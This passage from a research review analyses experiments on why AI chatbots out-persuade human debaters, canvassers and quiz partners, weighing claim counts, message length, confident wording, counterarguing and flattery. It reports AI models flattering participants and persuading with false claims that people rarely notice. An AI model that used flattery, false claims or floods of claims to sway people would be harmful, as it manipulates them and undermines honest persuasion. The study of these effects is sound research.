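Total words predict the tie better than claims do. Constrained AI wrote about 350 words per conversation and the debaters about 280, a difference of only a third of a doubling. By the same method, that difference should be worth about 0.6 pp, well inside the interval. This doesn't make length the real cause, given how little the No Facts version achieved with its 829 words. Claims were also more strongly linked to persuasion than length was when Hackenburg and colleagues put both into one statistical model. But the tie,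 taken alone, is better evidence for throughput in general than for claims in particular.

### The missing experiment

To isolate the effect of factual claims, an experiment would have to change their number while keeping length and delay the same. No one appears to have run such an experiment on political attitudes. It could use a single AI model with four sets of instructions and a fixed delay of, say, 20 seconds.

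| Version | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Long, many claims | 1,900 | 37 |
| Long, fewer claims | 1,900 | 12 |
| Short, many claims for its length | 350 | 12 |
| Short, few claims | 350 | 5 |

The most important comparison is between the long and short versions with 12 claims. If having fewer claims explains the whole loss in the expert contest, the long version with 12 claims should do about 4 percentage points worse than the long version with 37, and no better than the short version with 12. If length explains the loss, the two long versions should tie and both should beat the short ones. Repeating the long versions with a 92-second delay would show how waiting affects persuasion.

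The experiment would be large but feasible. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 1,396 conversations with Constrained AI, and their margins of error suggest that about 1,400 conversations per version would be enough to detect a difference of 2 percentage points.

Models would probably follow instructions about the number of claims as loosely as they followed those about length, but the same daily correction would work. If the goal were 12 claims per conversation and a model had averaged 15 over the first half of the experiment, its target for the second half would be 9.

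It is hard to decide what should replace the missing claims. Experiments that used instructions to change the number of claims have changed other things as well. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training, prompt and personalisation had an effect of 15.9 percentage points and made 22.1 claims per conversation, compared with averages of 9.4 points and 5.6 claims. But too many other features differed for the comparison to show how much each claim added to the effect.

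Filling the space with stories or sympathy would repeat the problem with the No Facts version. Adding detail to the remaining claims wouldn't work either, because each new date or figure might count as another claim. The best filler is probably reasoning about the facts the AI has already given, such as why higher passenger numbers would matter to this persuadee. That reasoning could itself be persuasive, so researchers would need to try several kinds of filler and see whether the results agreed. *Just the Facts* calls for similar tests that vary the amount of evidence in finer steps and separately vary how specific, well sourced and personal it is.

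Researchers should also test the version with 350 words and five claims against the coached debaters, with replies at the debaters' pace. It would be the first AI persuader to match them in length, delay and number of claims. If it lost by several points, that would show that the debaters were more persuasive per claim, an advantage that Constrained AI's extra claims had offset. If the result were another tie, the difference between five and 12 claims would matter very little, and the claims explanation would depend on what happens at much higher numbers.

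## Do claim counts account for the difference statistically?

Claim counts can statistically account for AI's lead in the expert contest study. When Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the number of claims in each conversation, they found no clear difference in persuasion between AI and humans. This doesn't prove that the claims caused AI's lead, because the researchers randomly assigned persuadees to persuaders but didn't randomize the number of claims. Something else that tends to come with more claims could be the cause.

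### Thirteen averages on one line

Hackenburg and colleagues plotted the average number of claims against persuasive effect for 13 conditions, some human and some AI. With claims on a logarithmic scale, a straight line accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across conditions (R² = 0.89).

That figure alone would be weak evidence that claim counts explain AI's lead. AI made many more claims than the humans and persuaded more, so a line joining the human and AI clusters would fit well whatever caused the lead. Typing speed would probably have produced a good fit too. More usefully, the relationship also held within each cluster, with an R² of 0.89 among the human conditions and 0.90 among the AI ones.

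The human line rests on only four points, though, one for each kind of human persuader in the first two experiments: random laypeople, selected laypeople, debaters and coached debaters. With four points, two unrelated quantities would produce an R² of 0.89 or more about 6% of the time. The groups also differ in much more than their claims, since a champion debater has many skills that a random layperson lacks. The pattern still held when the researchers added the canvassers and three more AI conditions from the third experiment.

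Claims accounted for less of the variation in persuasive effects in the levers study, at 44%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports 75% for the leading models from major AI companies. R² tends to be higher when conditions differ more widely in their number of claims, and the expert contest had a very wide range, from about three to 37. Its closer fit therefore doesn't show that each claim was more persuasive there.

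### What the logarithmic scale assumes

The line has this form:

persuasive effect = a + b × log₂(claims)

Each doubling of claims adds the same amount, b, so each extra claim adds less than the one before. If claims caused the whole gap between ordinary AI and Constrained AI, a doubling would add 2.6 pp. The fourth claim would then add about 1.1 pp and the thirty-eighth 0.1 pp. This seems plausible, because someone who has just read 37 facts about the state pension will hardly notice one more.

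The assumption that each claim adds the same amount of persuasion fits the contest results less well. At the levers study's rate of 0.30 pp per claim, AI's 34 extra claims should have put it about 10 pp ahead of the uncoached debaters, but it was 6.0 pp ahead in the first experiment.

A logarithmic scale can't include conversations with no claims, because zero has no logarithm. Even an AI instructed to lead with facts sometimes makes no checkable claims, as in 52 of the 1,500 conversations that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr studied. Humans who average three claims probably do so more often. A common remedy is to add one to every count, but this raises the logarithms of small counts more than those of large ones. It would shrink the gap between 3 claims and 37 from 3.6 doublings to 3.2.

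### Averages hide most of the variation

An R² of 0.89 between group averages can occur even when the relationship across individual conversations is very weak. People differ in how stubborn they are, what they already know and how carefully they move a slider, and averaging removes most of these differences.

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people's final attitudes had a standard deviation of 19.4 points after adjustment for starting attitudes, the policy and the type of disclosure. If attitudes varied about as much in the expert contest, an average over 1,000 conversations, roughly the target for each human group, would have a standard error of only about 0.6 points (19.4 ÷ √1,000).

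Suppose that the persuasive effects of the 13 conditions had a standard deviation of 3 points. Differences between conditions would then make up only about 2% of the variation between individuals:

3² ÷ (3² + 19.4²) = 9 ÷ 385 ≈ 0.02

Claims could account for nearly all of that 2% and still barely help predict whether a particular person will change their mind. A small share of the individual variation can still matter, because the contest set out to measure a shift of several points in the average.

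### Comparing AI and humans at the same number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues also analysed the conversations individually. Their regression, a statistical model that estimates several influences at once, looks like this in outline:

final attitude = b₀ + b₁ × starting attitude + b₂ × log(claims) + b₃ × human + issue + previous conversations + persuader + persuadee + error

The "human" variable is 1 for a human persuader and 0 for an AI. The issue term allows for differences between the ten policies. The next term counts the persuadee's earlier conversations, since each person could take part up to five times. The persuader and persuadee terms allow some people to have consistently higher or lower results. Without them, the model would treat 25 conversations with one debater as if they were with 25 different debaters.

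The human coefficient, b₃, estimates how much more or less persuasive a human would be than an AI that made the same number of claims on the same issue. It should be close to zero if claim counts explain AI's whole lead, and around −5 or −6 pp, roughly the size of AI's lead over a typical human group, if they explain none of it.

The first row of the table shows the researchers' two estimates of b₃, one without Constrained AI and one with it. The other two rows show what each estimate would imply for the uncoached debaters, who made about 3 claims to AI's 37 and trailed it by 6.0 pp.

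| | Without Constrained AI | With Constrained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human coefficient (95% interval) | −0.9 pp (−3.0 to 1.1) | +1.4 pp (−0.1 to 3.0) |
| Part of AI's 6.0 pp lead due to claims | 5.1 pp (3.0 to 7.1) | 7.4 pp (5.9 to 9.0) |
| Implied gain per doubling of claims | 1.4 pp (0.8 to 2.0) | 2.0 pp (1.6 to 2.5) |

The paper's main text doesn't give the slope on claims, b₂, so the last row estimates it from the other figures. If debaters would still be 0.9 pp behind with as many claims as AI, the difference in claims must account for the other 5.1 pp of the 6.0 pp gap. Going from 3 claims to 37 takes 3.6 doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about 1.4 pp. This estimate is rough, because the coefficient describes all the human groups together and the ranges leave out the uncertainty in the 6.0 pp.

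In the right-hand column, the number of claims accounts for more than AI's whole lead, so humans would be slightly ahead if both made the same number.

Neither coefficient differs significantly from zero (p = 0.38 and p = 0.07), but this doesn't show that either is zero. Without Constrained AI, the interval rules out claims being irrelevant if the model is right. It still allows AI to be 3.0 pp more persuasive at the same number of claims, which would leave half of its lead over the debaters unexplained. With Constrained AI, the interval allows at most a very small AI lead, but a human lead of up to 3.0 pp.

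Researchers who want to argue that a difference is negligible can decide in advance how small it has to be. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this when they tested whether labelling a chatbot as AI makes it less persuasive. They set a limit of 3.7 points in either direction, and their 90% interval, −2.0 to 2.1, fell within it. Hackenburg and colleagues' coefficient would pass the same test, but 3.7 points is more than half of the lead they were trying to explain. With a limit of 1 point, neither version would pass.

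### Few humans make as many claims as AI

The regression compares humans and AI at the same number of claims, but without Constrained AI, few of them made similar numbers. A typical debater made three claims and a typical AI made 37. The model must estimate how a human making 37 claims would do by extending the pattern among humans far beyond their usual number of claims. If that pattern levels off at a different number of claims for humans than for AI, the coefficient will be wrong.

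Constrained AI made about 12 claims per conversation, which fills part of the gap. This is probably why adding it moved the coefficient by 2.3 pp. It was 4.2 pp less persuasive than ordinary AI and made a third as many claims, which makes claims appear to have a larger effect and leaves less of AI's lead for other factors to explain.

However, the same restriction made the AI's messages shorter and slower. If a regression includes the number of claims but not length or delay, its coefficient on claims will include the effects of all three.

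### Words and accurate claims

The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which is some evidence against the idea that people are simply impressed by long messages. The evidence is stronger because word counts are exact while the claim counter makes mistakes, and errors in a measure usually weaken its link with an outcome.

But the number of claims in a message may also reflect its quality. A well-supported argument will contain more claims than vague encouragement of the same length, and it could be more persuasive because it is better reasoned. Adding length to the model doesn't remove this problem.

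Counting only accurate claims made the prediction worse, lowering R² from 0.89 to 0.75. If people responded only to true information, leaving out the false claims should have improved the fit. The drop suggests that false claims also help persuade people, which fits the earlier finding that persuadees rarely notice them.

The difference between 0.75 and 0.89 is less reliable than it looks. With only 13 points, one or two unusual models could move either figure. The count of accurate claims is also open to two kinds of error, because a model has to find each claim and then judge whether it is true. In the levers study, professional fact-checkers' judgments of accuracy correlated at 0.84 with the model's. These errors could lower the R² even if only the true claims persuaded people.

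### How an adjustment can mislead

The regression can show how much of AI's lead comes from claims only if it leaves out no factor that both increases the number of claims and makes a conversation more persuasive.

Suppose a conversation moves people by 12 points if the persuader explains how a policy would affect them personally, and by 4 points otherwise. Factual claims have no effect of their own, but persuaders who give this explanation also make many claims to support it.

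| | Claims | Change in attitude | AI conversations | Human conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal explanation | 20 | 12 points | 75 | 25 |
| No personal explanation | 5 | 4 points | 25 | 75 |

AI moves people by 10 points on average (0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4) and humans by 6, so AI leads by 4. But AI and human persuaders do equally well when they make the same number of claims, moving people by 12 points with 20 claims and by 4 points with five. Controlling for claim count therefore gives a human coefficient of zero, and claims appear to explain AI's entire lead, even though an AI that kept its explanations and dropped its claims would be just as persuasive.

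Random assignment doesn't prevent this. It ensures that AI and human persuaders talk to similar people, but not that conversations with many claims are otherwise like those with few. The quiz study's analysis of confident wording has the same weakness.

Persuadees also affect the number of claims, because they decide how long to stay and can ask questions that prompt more claims, such as "what would that cost?" Someone who is curious and open to persuasion may ask more questions, receive more claims and also change their mind more. In that case, the correlation between claims and persuasion would overstate the effect of the claims.

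The bias can also go the other way, because sceptical people sometimes stay to argue. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told some participants that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. These participants sent slightly more messages than those who weren't told (3.4 against 3.0), so they probably received more claims, but their attitudes moved half as far (6.3 points against 12.6). Leaving this disclosure out of the analysis could make extra claims appear to reduce persuasion.

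Persuadees' requests for more information can't explain all of AI's extra claims, since most of the gap came from the length of its messages. AI can also persuade without such requests. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, some conspiracy believers received a single tailored message from GPT-5.2 and couldn't ask for more. That message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full dialogue (95% interval 58% to 101%).

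The regression also uses a single slope, which assumes that an additional claim is equally persuasive whether a human or an AI makes it. That assumption fails if human debaters choose their facts better than AI does, and the size of the human coefficient then depends on the number of claims at which one compares the two sides. Separate slopes for humans and AI would remove the assumption, but their claim counts overlap so little that the comparison would become even less certain.

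Finally, errors in the claim counter could push the result in either direction. Random errors make claims look less important than they are. But if the counter systematically misses claims in hurried human writing, humans look more persuasive per claim than they are. If it missed half of those claims, correcting the error at 1.4 pp per doubling of claims would move the human coefficient from −0.9 to −2.3 pp, so claims would explain less of AI's lead.

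Given these problems, Hackenburg and colleagues are suitably cautious in calling the pattern consistent with claims accounting for much of AI's advantage. The regression shows that the claims explanation passes a test it could have failed. If AI had kept a lead of 5 or 6 pp at the same number of claims, the explanation would be in serious doubt.

### Why might more claims persuade?

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims could be effective. The simplest is that each claim gives the persuadee a little more reason to agree. Later claims would add less if they repeated earlier points, which would fit the logarithmic scale.

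Another possibility is that most claims have no effect, but a persuader who makes more of them is more likely to make one that matters to the particular person. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of mattering, the chance that at least one of n claims did would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 14% with three claims, 46% with 12 and 85% with 37.

This could also explain why Constrained AI only tied with the coached debaters. A debater making 4.6 claims would have the same 46% chance if each claim were 12.5% likely to succeed instead of 5%. Someone with years of practice at reading an opponent might well choose facts two and a half times as effectively. In the small experiment with invented statistics, AI did best when it chose figures to suit the participant, which fits this explanation, but the margins of error were very wide.

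The third reason is that people may treat a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, without weighing the claims themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who found that giving people more arguments could persuade them, even if the arguments were weak, when the issue had little personal relevance to them. When the issue did affect them, the quality of the arguments mattered more.

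False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones, which fits this account but also fits the others if people believe what they read. AI's lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, who may rely more on such shortcuts.

*Just the Facts* found that AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 9.8 points among people who considered it very important to their worldview and by 14.7 points among everyone else. The difference is in the direction Petty and Cacioppo's finding would suggest, but it could easily be due to chance.

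The paper also reanalysed an earlier experiment with 623 people and found a larger effect among those who said they were more willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence. Each standard deviation on this scale was associated with an extra 3.7 points of persuasion (95% interval 0.5 to 7.0). If the number of arguments alone persuaded people, the more reflective ones should have been harder to persuade. However, participants answered these questions about 12 days after the conversation, so being persuaded may have made some of them see themselves as more open-minded.

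An experiment could separate the three accounts by first asking people what would change their mind. One AI would then make five claims about that point, and another would make the same five plus 20 true but irrelevant ones. If the irrelevant claims made the AI more persuasive, people would be responding to the number of claims. If they made no difference, AI's long messages would work mainly because they are likely to include something the person cares about.

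## What else could explain the AI advantage?

AI might beat human persuaders because it sounds more certain, because people argue back less, or because it flatters them. Confident wording may have helped AI in the quiz study, but it can't explain AI's lead in the expert contest, where the humans used more emphatic words than the AI. Flattery and people's beliefs about who they are talking to probably add little. The most plausible alternative explanation is that people argue back less, but making many claims may persuade people partly by causing this.

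### Sounding certain

Liu and colleagues searched the quiz chats for language features that could explain Claude's lead over the human persuaders. They counted words, scored how positive or negative the language was, and measured how often persuaders used three kinds of expression. Hedges, such as "maybe" and "probably", soften a statement. Boosters, such as "really" and "strongly", strengthen it. Maximizers, such as "completely" and "totally", express the highest degree.

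The researchers then fitted a mediation model, which divides Claude's lead into the parts that run through each feature, called indirect effects, and a remainder. Each indirect effect multiplies two numbers:

indirect effect = a × b

Here a is how much more of the feature Claude's messages contained than the humans' did, and b is how much compliance changed with each extra unit of it, holding the other features and the type of persuader constant. Claude used 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than the humans, and each additional maximizer per 100 words went with 9.8 more points of compliance. Multiplying these rounded figures gives about 1.5 points, and the paper reports 1.41.

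| Feature | Claude compared with humans | Indirect effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 622 more words per quiz | 4.84 points | 0.12 |
| Maximizers | More | 1.41 points | 0.005 |
| Boosters | Fewer | 0.30 points | 0.48 |
| Hedges | Fewer | −0.18 points | 0.68 |
| Positive language | About the same | About −0.2 points | 0.30 |

Only maximizers had a statistically significant indirect effect, so Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's lead may come partly from its willingness to make extremely confident claims. But that effect was 1.41 points, less than a fifth of Claude's 7.9-point lead in this model. The estimate for word count is more than three times as large, though its wide interval includes zero (−1.4 to 10.9). Claude wrote far more than nearly every human, so the model can hardly separate the effect of length from the effect of being Claude. With word count as the only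 feature, its indirect effect was 6.5 points and borderline significant. The quiz study therefore doesn't rule out length as an explanation. It also can't compare confident wording with factual claims, because nobody counted the claims.

The result for maximizers is suspiciously large for such a small difference in wording. Claude wrote about 700 words over a ten-question quiz, so 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words means roughly one extra per quiz. If the 1.41-point gain were causal, a persuader who added a single "completely" to each quiz would gain about one extra answer every seven quizzes. More likely, the word is a marker of something else, such as a generally assured tone, and the researchers warn that it may stand in for features they didn't measure.

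The list of maximizers has only eight words. It includes "ultimately", which needn't express conviction, but leaves out "definitely", which Claude used five times in two of the four published example chats. The count is therefore a rough measure of how certain either side sounded.

DeepSeek's results also suggest that confident wording doesn't explain much of AI's advantage. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive. In the same kind of model, its maximizers had an indirect effect of 1.61 points, while something unmeasured lowered its persuasiveness by 4.6 points.

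### Why did the two contests disagree?

In the expert contest study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the human persuaders. Adjusting for all three did not reduce AI's lead, so emphatic wording can't explain why it beat the humans there.

The task may explain part of the conflict. A quiz question has a right answer, and a partner who sounds sure may know it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research on the "confidence heuristic", in which people treat confident speakers as more knowledgeable. Confidence is less informative in a political argument, where a stranger who is sure about the pension age may just have strong opinions.

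The prompts differed too. The quiz prompt told Claude to write casually, make occasional typos and match its partner's tone, which encourages words like "totally". The models in the expert contest were instructed to lead with facts, which encourages plainer prose. The models were also different, and debaters may use more emphatic language than ordinary quiz participants. No experiment has varied these factors separately. The prompt and the task seem more likely explanations than the model, since Claude and DeepSeek both used more maximizers than humans under the same quiz prompt.

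Counting emphatic words can also miss the confidence of a flat statement of fact. "Passenger numbers rose by 38 per cent" contains no hedge, booster or maximizer, but it sounds surer than "I'm absolutely convinced that people would use the buses". An AI that makes 37 statements like the first may sound very confident because of its claims, even if it uses none of the words on the list.

### Less time to object

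People resist persuasion partly by thinking of objections, which psychologists call counterarguing. AI's long, rapid messages may leave them little time for this.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer one piece of evidence against this explanation. Opinions that people change without much thought tend to change back sooner, so if people had been too busy to object, AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans'. The researchers contacted persuadees again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies.

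| | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect months later (95% interval) | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

AI's effect did not fade faster than humans' did, but this is a weak test because so little of either effect was left. Dividing the ends of each interval by the original effect suggests that AI kept roughly 3% to 26% of its effect and humans kept up to roughly 26% of theirs. Humans could have kept a much larger share than AI, or none.

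Effortful thinking may also protect people. In their first three experiments, Jones and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure participants' "need for cognition", the tendency to enjoy and engage in hard thinking. AI advisors were about 4 percentage points less successful with people who scored one standard deviation higher. Self-rated knowledge of physics, logic or probability gave no such protection. The researchers suggest that people had to work through fluent arguments full of information to resist them, which some were less willing to do. These experiments had no human advisors, though, so they don't show that AI suppresses objections more than a person would.

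If AI succeeds mainly because people don't argue back, encouraging them to argue should make it less persuasive. *Just the Facts* included a version that asked conspiracy believers to debate the AI. The AI was not detectably less persuasive in this version than in the standard one, although the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

### Does it matter who people think they are talking to?

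People may also argue less with an AI because they see no point in trying to change its mind. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Their partner was always a language model that argued against the opinion they gave at the start, but the researchers told some participants that it was a chatbot and others that it was another participant.

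Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more likely to adopt the opposing view. The replies came from the same kind of source in both groups, so the difference must have come from what participants believed about their partner. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many thought that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. The account doesn't give the size of the difference between the groups, so it is hard to say how much of AI's lead this belief could explain.

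*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found no advantage from being seen as an AI. In this experiment, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with an AI that argued against it using facts and evidence. The researchers randomly described the AI as an AI tool or a human expert, and the conversations reduced belief about equally under both descriptions. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* goes further, concluding in the rest of its title that chatbots do so "not because of but despite being perceived as AI".

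These findings conflict less than they seem to. The experiment with 955 people compared an AI with a human expert, while Tomaino compared an AI with another participant. People may see as little point in arguing with an expert as with a machine. Facts can also do more to settle whether a conspiracy happened than to settle when to go jogging, so Tomaino's topics left more room for other influences. Tomaino's comparison is closer to the persuasion contests, because the humans in those contests weren't labeled as experts.

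The contests provide a rough check on how much it matters whether people believe they are talking to an AI. At the end of the quiz, 91% of the people paired with Claude identified it as an AI. Among people who were paired with a human and answered the question, 51% also thought their partner was an AI. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in compliance between people who mistook their human partner for an AI and those who didn't.

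The belief that the partner was an AI was only 40 percentage points more common with Claude than with humans. To produce Claude's whole lead of 7.6 points, that belief would have to raise compliance by about 19 points (7.6 ÷ 0.4). A difference that large should have been obvious between groups of 161 and 157 people. A difference of four or five points could have gone undetected, and would explain about 2 points of the lead. However, people formed these beliefs from the chat itself, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

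Jones and colleagues found a similar result in the reasoning contest. Just over half of the people with a human advisor thought the advisor was an AI, and they were about as easy to persuade as those who didn't. Only nine people mistook GPT-5 for a human, which is too few for a comparison.

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell persuadees whether their partner was a human or an AI, or ask them to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question might have affected later ones. So we don't know how persuadees' beliefs about their partner affected the throttling experiment. They rated Constrained AI as more human than ordinary AI, so they may have argued with it more, and this may explain some of its lost persuasiveness. A future contest could test the effect of this belief by telling a random half of the people paired with debaters that their partner is an AI. If the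 debaters did better with that half, part of AI's advantage would come from people believing they are talking to an AI.

### Flattery and rapport

Jones and colleagues analysed conversations in which people initially disagreed with an AI advisor, and found that flattery was the strategy most strongly linked to success. The odds of persuading someone were 1.55 times as high when the AI flattered them. If the AI persuaded 70% of people without flattery, that would mean 78% with it. The odds ratio rose to 1.83 when the researchers accounted for the other strategies in the same conversation.

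Flattery may be linked to success because AIs compliment people who have started to agree, not because the compliments persuade them. The models did flatter people more when the two sides agreed from the start. The researchers therefore looked only at the AI's first message and adjusted for features of the participant's opening message, such as its length and whether it expressed disagreement. Flattery was the only strategy that still predicted success, with an odds ratio of 2.49. This makes it less likely that the success came first, but as the researchers say, only an experiment that assigns flattery at random could establish the cause.

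Even if flattery works, it was too rare to explain much of GPT-5's lead over humans. GPT-5 flattered people more often than the human advisors did, but still in only 8% of conversations. The older GPT-4.5 did so in 40% on the same questions. If the human advisors never flattered anyone, and flattery raised success from 50% to 71%, as an odds ratio of 2.49 implies, it would add less than 2 percentage points to GPT-5's average (0.08 × 21). On the first question, GPT-5 led the human advisors by 33 points among people who had disagreed.

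GPT-5 also acknowledged people's views more often than humans did, with phrases such as "I get why you'd think that", and used more analogies. Neither seems to explain its success. Acknowledgment was associated with lower odds of success (odds ratio 0.39), probably because the AI used it when people were resisting. The association disappeared when the analysis accounted for that resistance and other strategies. Analogies, mathematics and appeals to general principles didn't predict success either.

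Some evidence suggests that AI is good at building rapport, which involves more than flattery. In a lifestyle experiment with 33 participants, described by UBC Science, people found GPT-4 more pleasant than the human persuaders. GPT-4 agreed with participants more often and offered more pleasantries, but it also wrote eight sentences for every two from a human and gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands. With so few participants and so many differences, the experiment can't show whether the pleasantries or the information made GPT-4 more persuasive.

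Participants in the expert contest's donation experiment rated AI as more empathetic and enjoyable than professional canvassers, though they may have done so only because it had persuaded them. Experiments that directly varied tone or listening have found little benefit. In the conspiracy experiment with 955 people, giving the AI a human-like conversational tone made no significant difference. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment by Santoro, Broockman and colleagues in which adding high-quality, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. In the levers study, the prompt that told AI to listen first was less persuasive than one that simply told it to persuade.

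### Taking the facts away

*Just the Facts* provides the most direct evidence that AI needs facts to persuade people. The study had 1,297 people take part in eight versions of a conversation with GPT-4. Five were the debate and the four versions compared earlier. Another openly told people that the AI would try to persuade them, and the last two checked whether the method of measuring belief affected the results.

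Only the No Facts version did clearly worse than the standard one (95% interval for the difference 2.8 to 11.4 points). When people were openly told about the attempt to persuade them, their belief still fell by an average of 9.1 points. According to *Just the Facts*, the data were 6.5 times as likely if the announcement made no difference as if it did. This suggests that AI can persuade people who are on their guard, at least when good evidence supports its case.

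The researchers also found that, of the AI's strategies, only reasoning-based tactics significantly mediated the change in belief. Participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. People aren't always right about what changed their minds, but their answers match the effect of removing the facts.

The experiment shows that facts make AI more persuasive, but it included no human persuaders, so it doesn't show whether facts are why AI beats humans. Human debaters also use facts, only fewer of them, and removing nearly all the facts is a more drastic change than making 12 claims instead of 37. The No Facts version also lost its reasoning, so AI may win partly because it uses facts to build better arguments.

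### Rivals and partners

Flattery, emphatic wording and the belief that one is talking to an AI could each explain the AI advantage without relying on the number of claims, because each could work in a message with no checkable facts. If the regression by Hackenburg and colleagues is right, influences unrelated to the number of claims could add at most about 3 percentage points to AI's lead.

That limit doesn't apply to better reasoning or weaker counterarguing. Both probably go along with a higher number of claims, so a statistical adjustment for claims would also remove much of their effect.

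Making more claims could also help AI persuade people because they can't rebut them all, even if no single claim is especially convincing. Ordinary AI made almost six claims per message, while a coached debater made about one. Someone who can rebut one claim per reply could answer everything the debater says but would leave about five of the AI's claims unanswered.

An experiment could test whether AI's advantage depends on people having too little time or inclination to object. The same AI would send everyone equally long and equally factual messages, but a random half of the persuadees would have to write down their objections before reading on. If the AI persuaded that half much less, the answer would be yes. If it persuaded both halves equally, the claims would have to work in some other way.

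## Where does the explanation not fit, or remain untested?

The claims explanation works better for opinions than for actions. When an AI tried to get people to sign petitions, leading with facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies. Yet AI raised far more money for charity than professional canvassers did. AI's lead also shrank when people caught it arguing for wrong answers, and most of the lead disappeared within months. Nobody seems to have compared AI and human persuaders in speech, where humans could make claims much faster than in writing. Few people outside an experiment are likely to read 37 claims from a stranger.

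### Signing a petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can change people's actions as well as their opinions. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, an AI tried to persuade each participant to sign a real petition, such as one from the Woodland Trust to protect trees. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

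The first experiment compared the "information" prompt, which had changed attitudes most, with prompts drawn at random from 200 others. The information prompt raised support for the petition almost three times as much (0.20 standard deviations against 0.07) but did not raise signing any more (about 12 points against 13).

In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies, including these four:

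| Strategy | What the AI did | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Chose freely among the other seven | 23.7 pp |
| Implementation intentions | Helped the person plan when, where and how to sign | 21.2 pp |
| Commitment escalation | Moved from shared values to a firm pledge | 20.6 pp |
| Issue information | Gave facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 pp |

The researchers didn't count claims, but they asked participants how much they had learned. In both experiments, the versions of the AI that participants said they learned more from also changed their opinions more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85). Learning had no such link with signing (−0.15 and −0.16). The signing correlations are imprecise because one experiment had only 15 versions and the other had eight. Their 95% intervals run from roughly −0.6 to 0.4 and from −0.8 to 0.6, so a modest link is possible, but one as strong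 as the link with opinions is very unlikely.

A likely reason is that the AI changed opinions in one group of people and increased signing in another. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions moved mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. More reasons to protect trees do little to change the opinion of someone who already wants to protect them, but that person may not have signed a petition yet.

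The information prompt still produced a lot of signatures, so facts about the issue didn't deter people from signing. But the prompt worked no better than approaches that presumably involved fewer claims. The study had no human persuaders, so it can't show why AI might beat humans at getting people to act.

### Giving money

In the fourth experiment of the expert contest study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each persuadee received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity after a text chat with Claude or one of the canvassers.

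Compared with a control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points (pp) of the bonus, or about 21 pence per person, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pp. AI's lead of 14.7 pp (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1) came more from larger gifts than from extra donors. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 pp higher with AI, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average.

AI still clearly outperformed canvassers when the goal was to get donations rather than change attitudes. Its effect on donations was about three times theirs, compared with a little under twice for attitudes. The donation ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 percentage points.

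This result does not fit the claims explanation well. If AI's advantage comes from making more claims, and more facts don't lead to more action, AI should have had little advantage here. The type of fact may resolve the conflict. Claude's instructions were to explain what a donation achieves, not why child poverty matters. In the petition study, that approach produced more signatures than giving facts about the issue, though fewer than planning or pledges did. Perhaps one fact about what £1 buys prompts more giving than ten about the scale of the problem, in which case the choice of facts matters, not the number.

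Persuadees' ratings don't settle whether factual claims explain the AI's advantage. They rated AI above the canvassers on all seven ways a conversation might lead someone to donate, including stirring emotion and making them expect to regret not giving. The largest gaps were in helping them plan to give (15.0 points) and leading them towards a commitment (12.6). Information about impact, the one strategy Claude was instructed to use, came third at 10.3. Either Claude went beyond its instructions, or people who had just given money rated everything about their partner more highly.

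The experiment also didn't include an AI limited to writing as briefly and slowly as a canvasser, so it can't show whether AI would have kept its lead under those limits. Testing one is the obvious next step. If the limited AI still raised two or three times as much as the canvassers, neither the number of claims nor typing speed could be the main reason for its lead.

Linch doubts that the result extends to larger donations. The canvassing firm's own record supports that doubt, because its donors gave an average of about £36 each (£824,297 ÷ 22,583 donors), and persuading someone by text to give up part of an unexpected £1 is a very different task. The effect also didn't last. When people received another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues found no detectable difference between those who had talked to AI and those who had talked to a canvasser.

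### Repeated questions and longer conversations

Claude's lead in the quiz study shrank as the questions went on. Liu and colleagues found a similar decline for DeepSeek, which started about 7 points ahead of the humans and lost 0.8 points per question.

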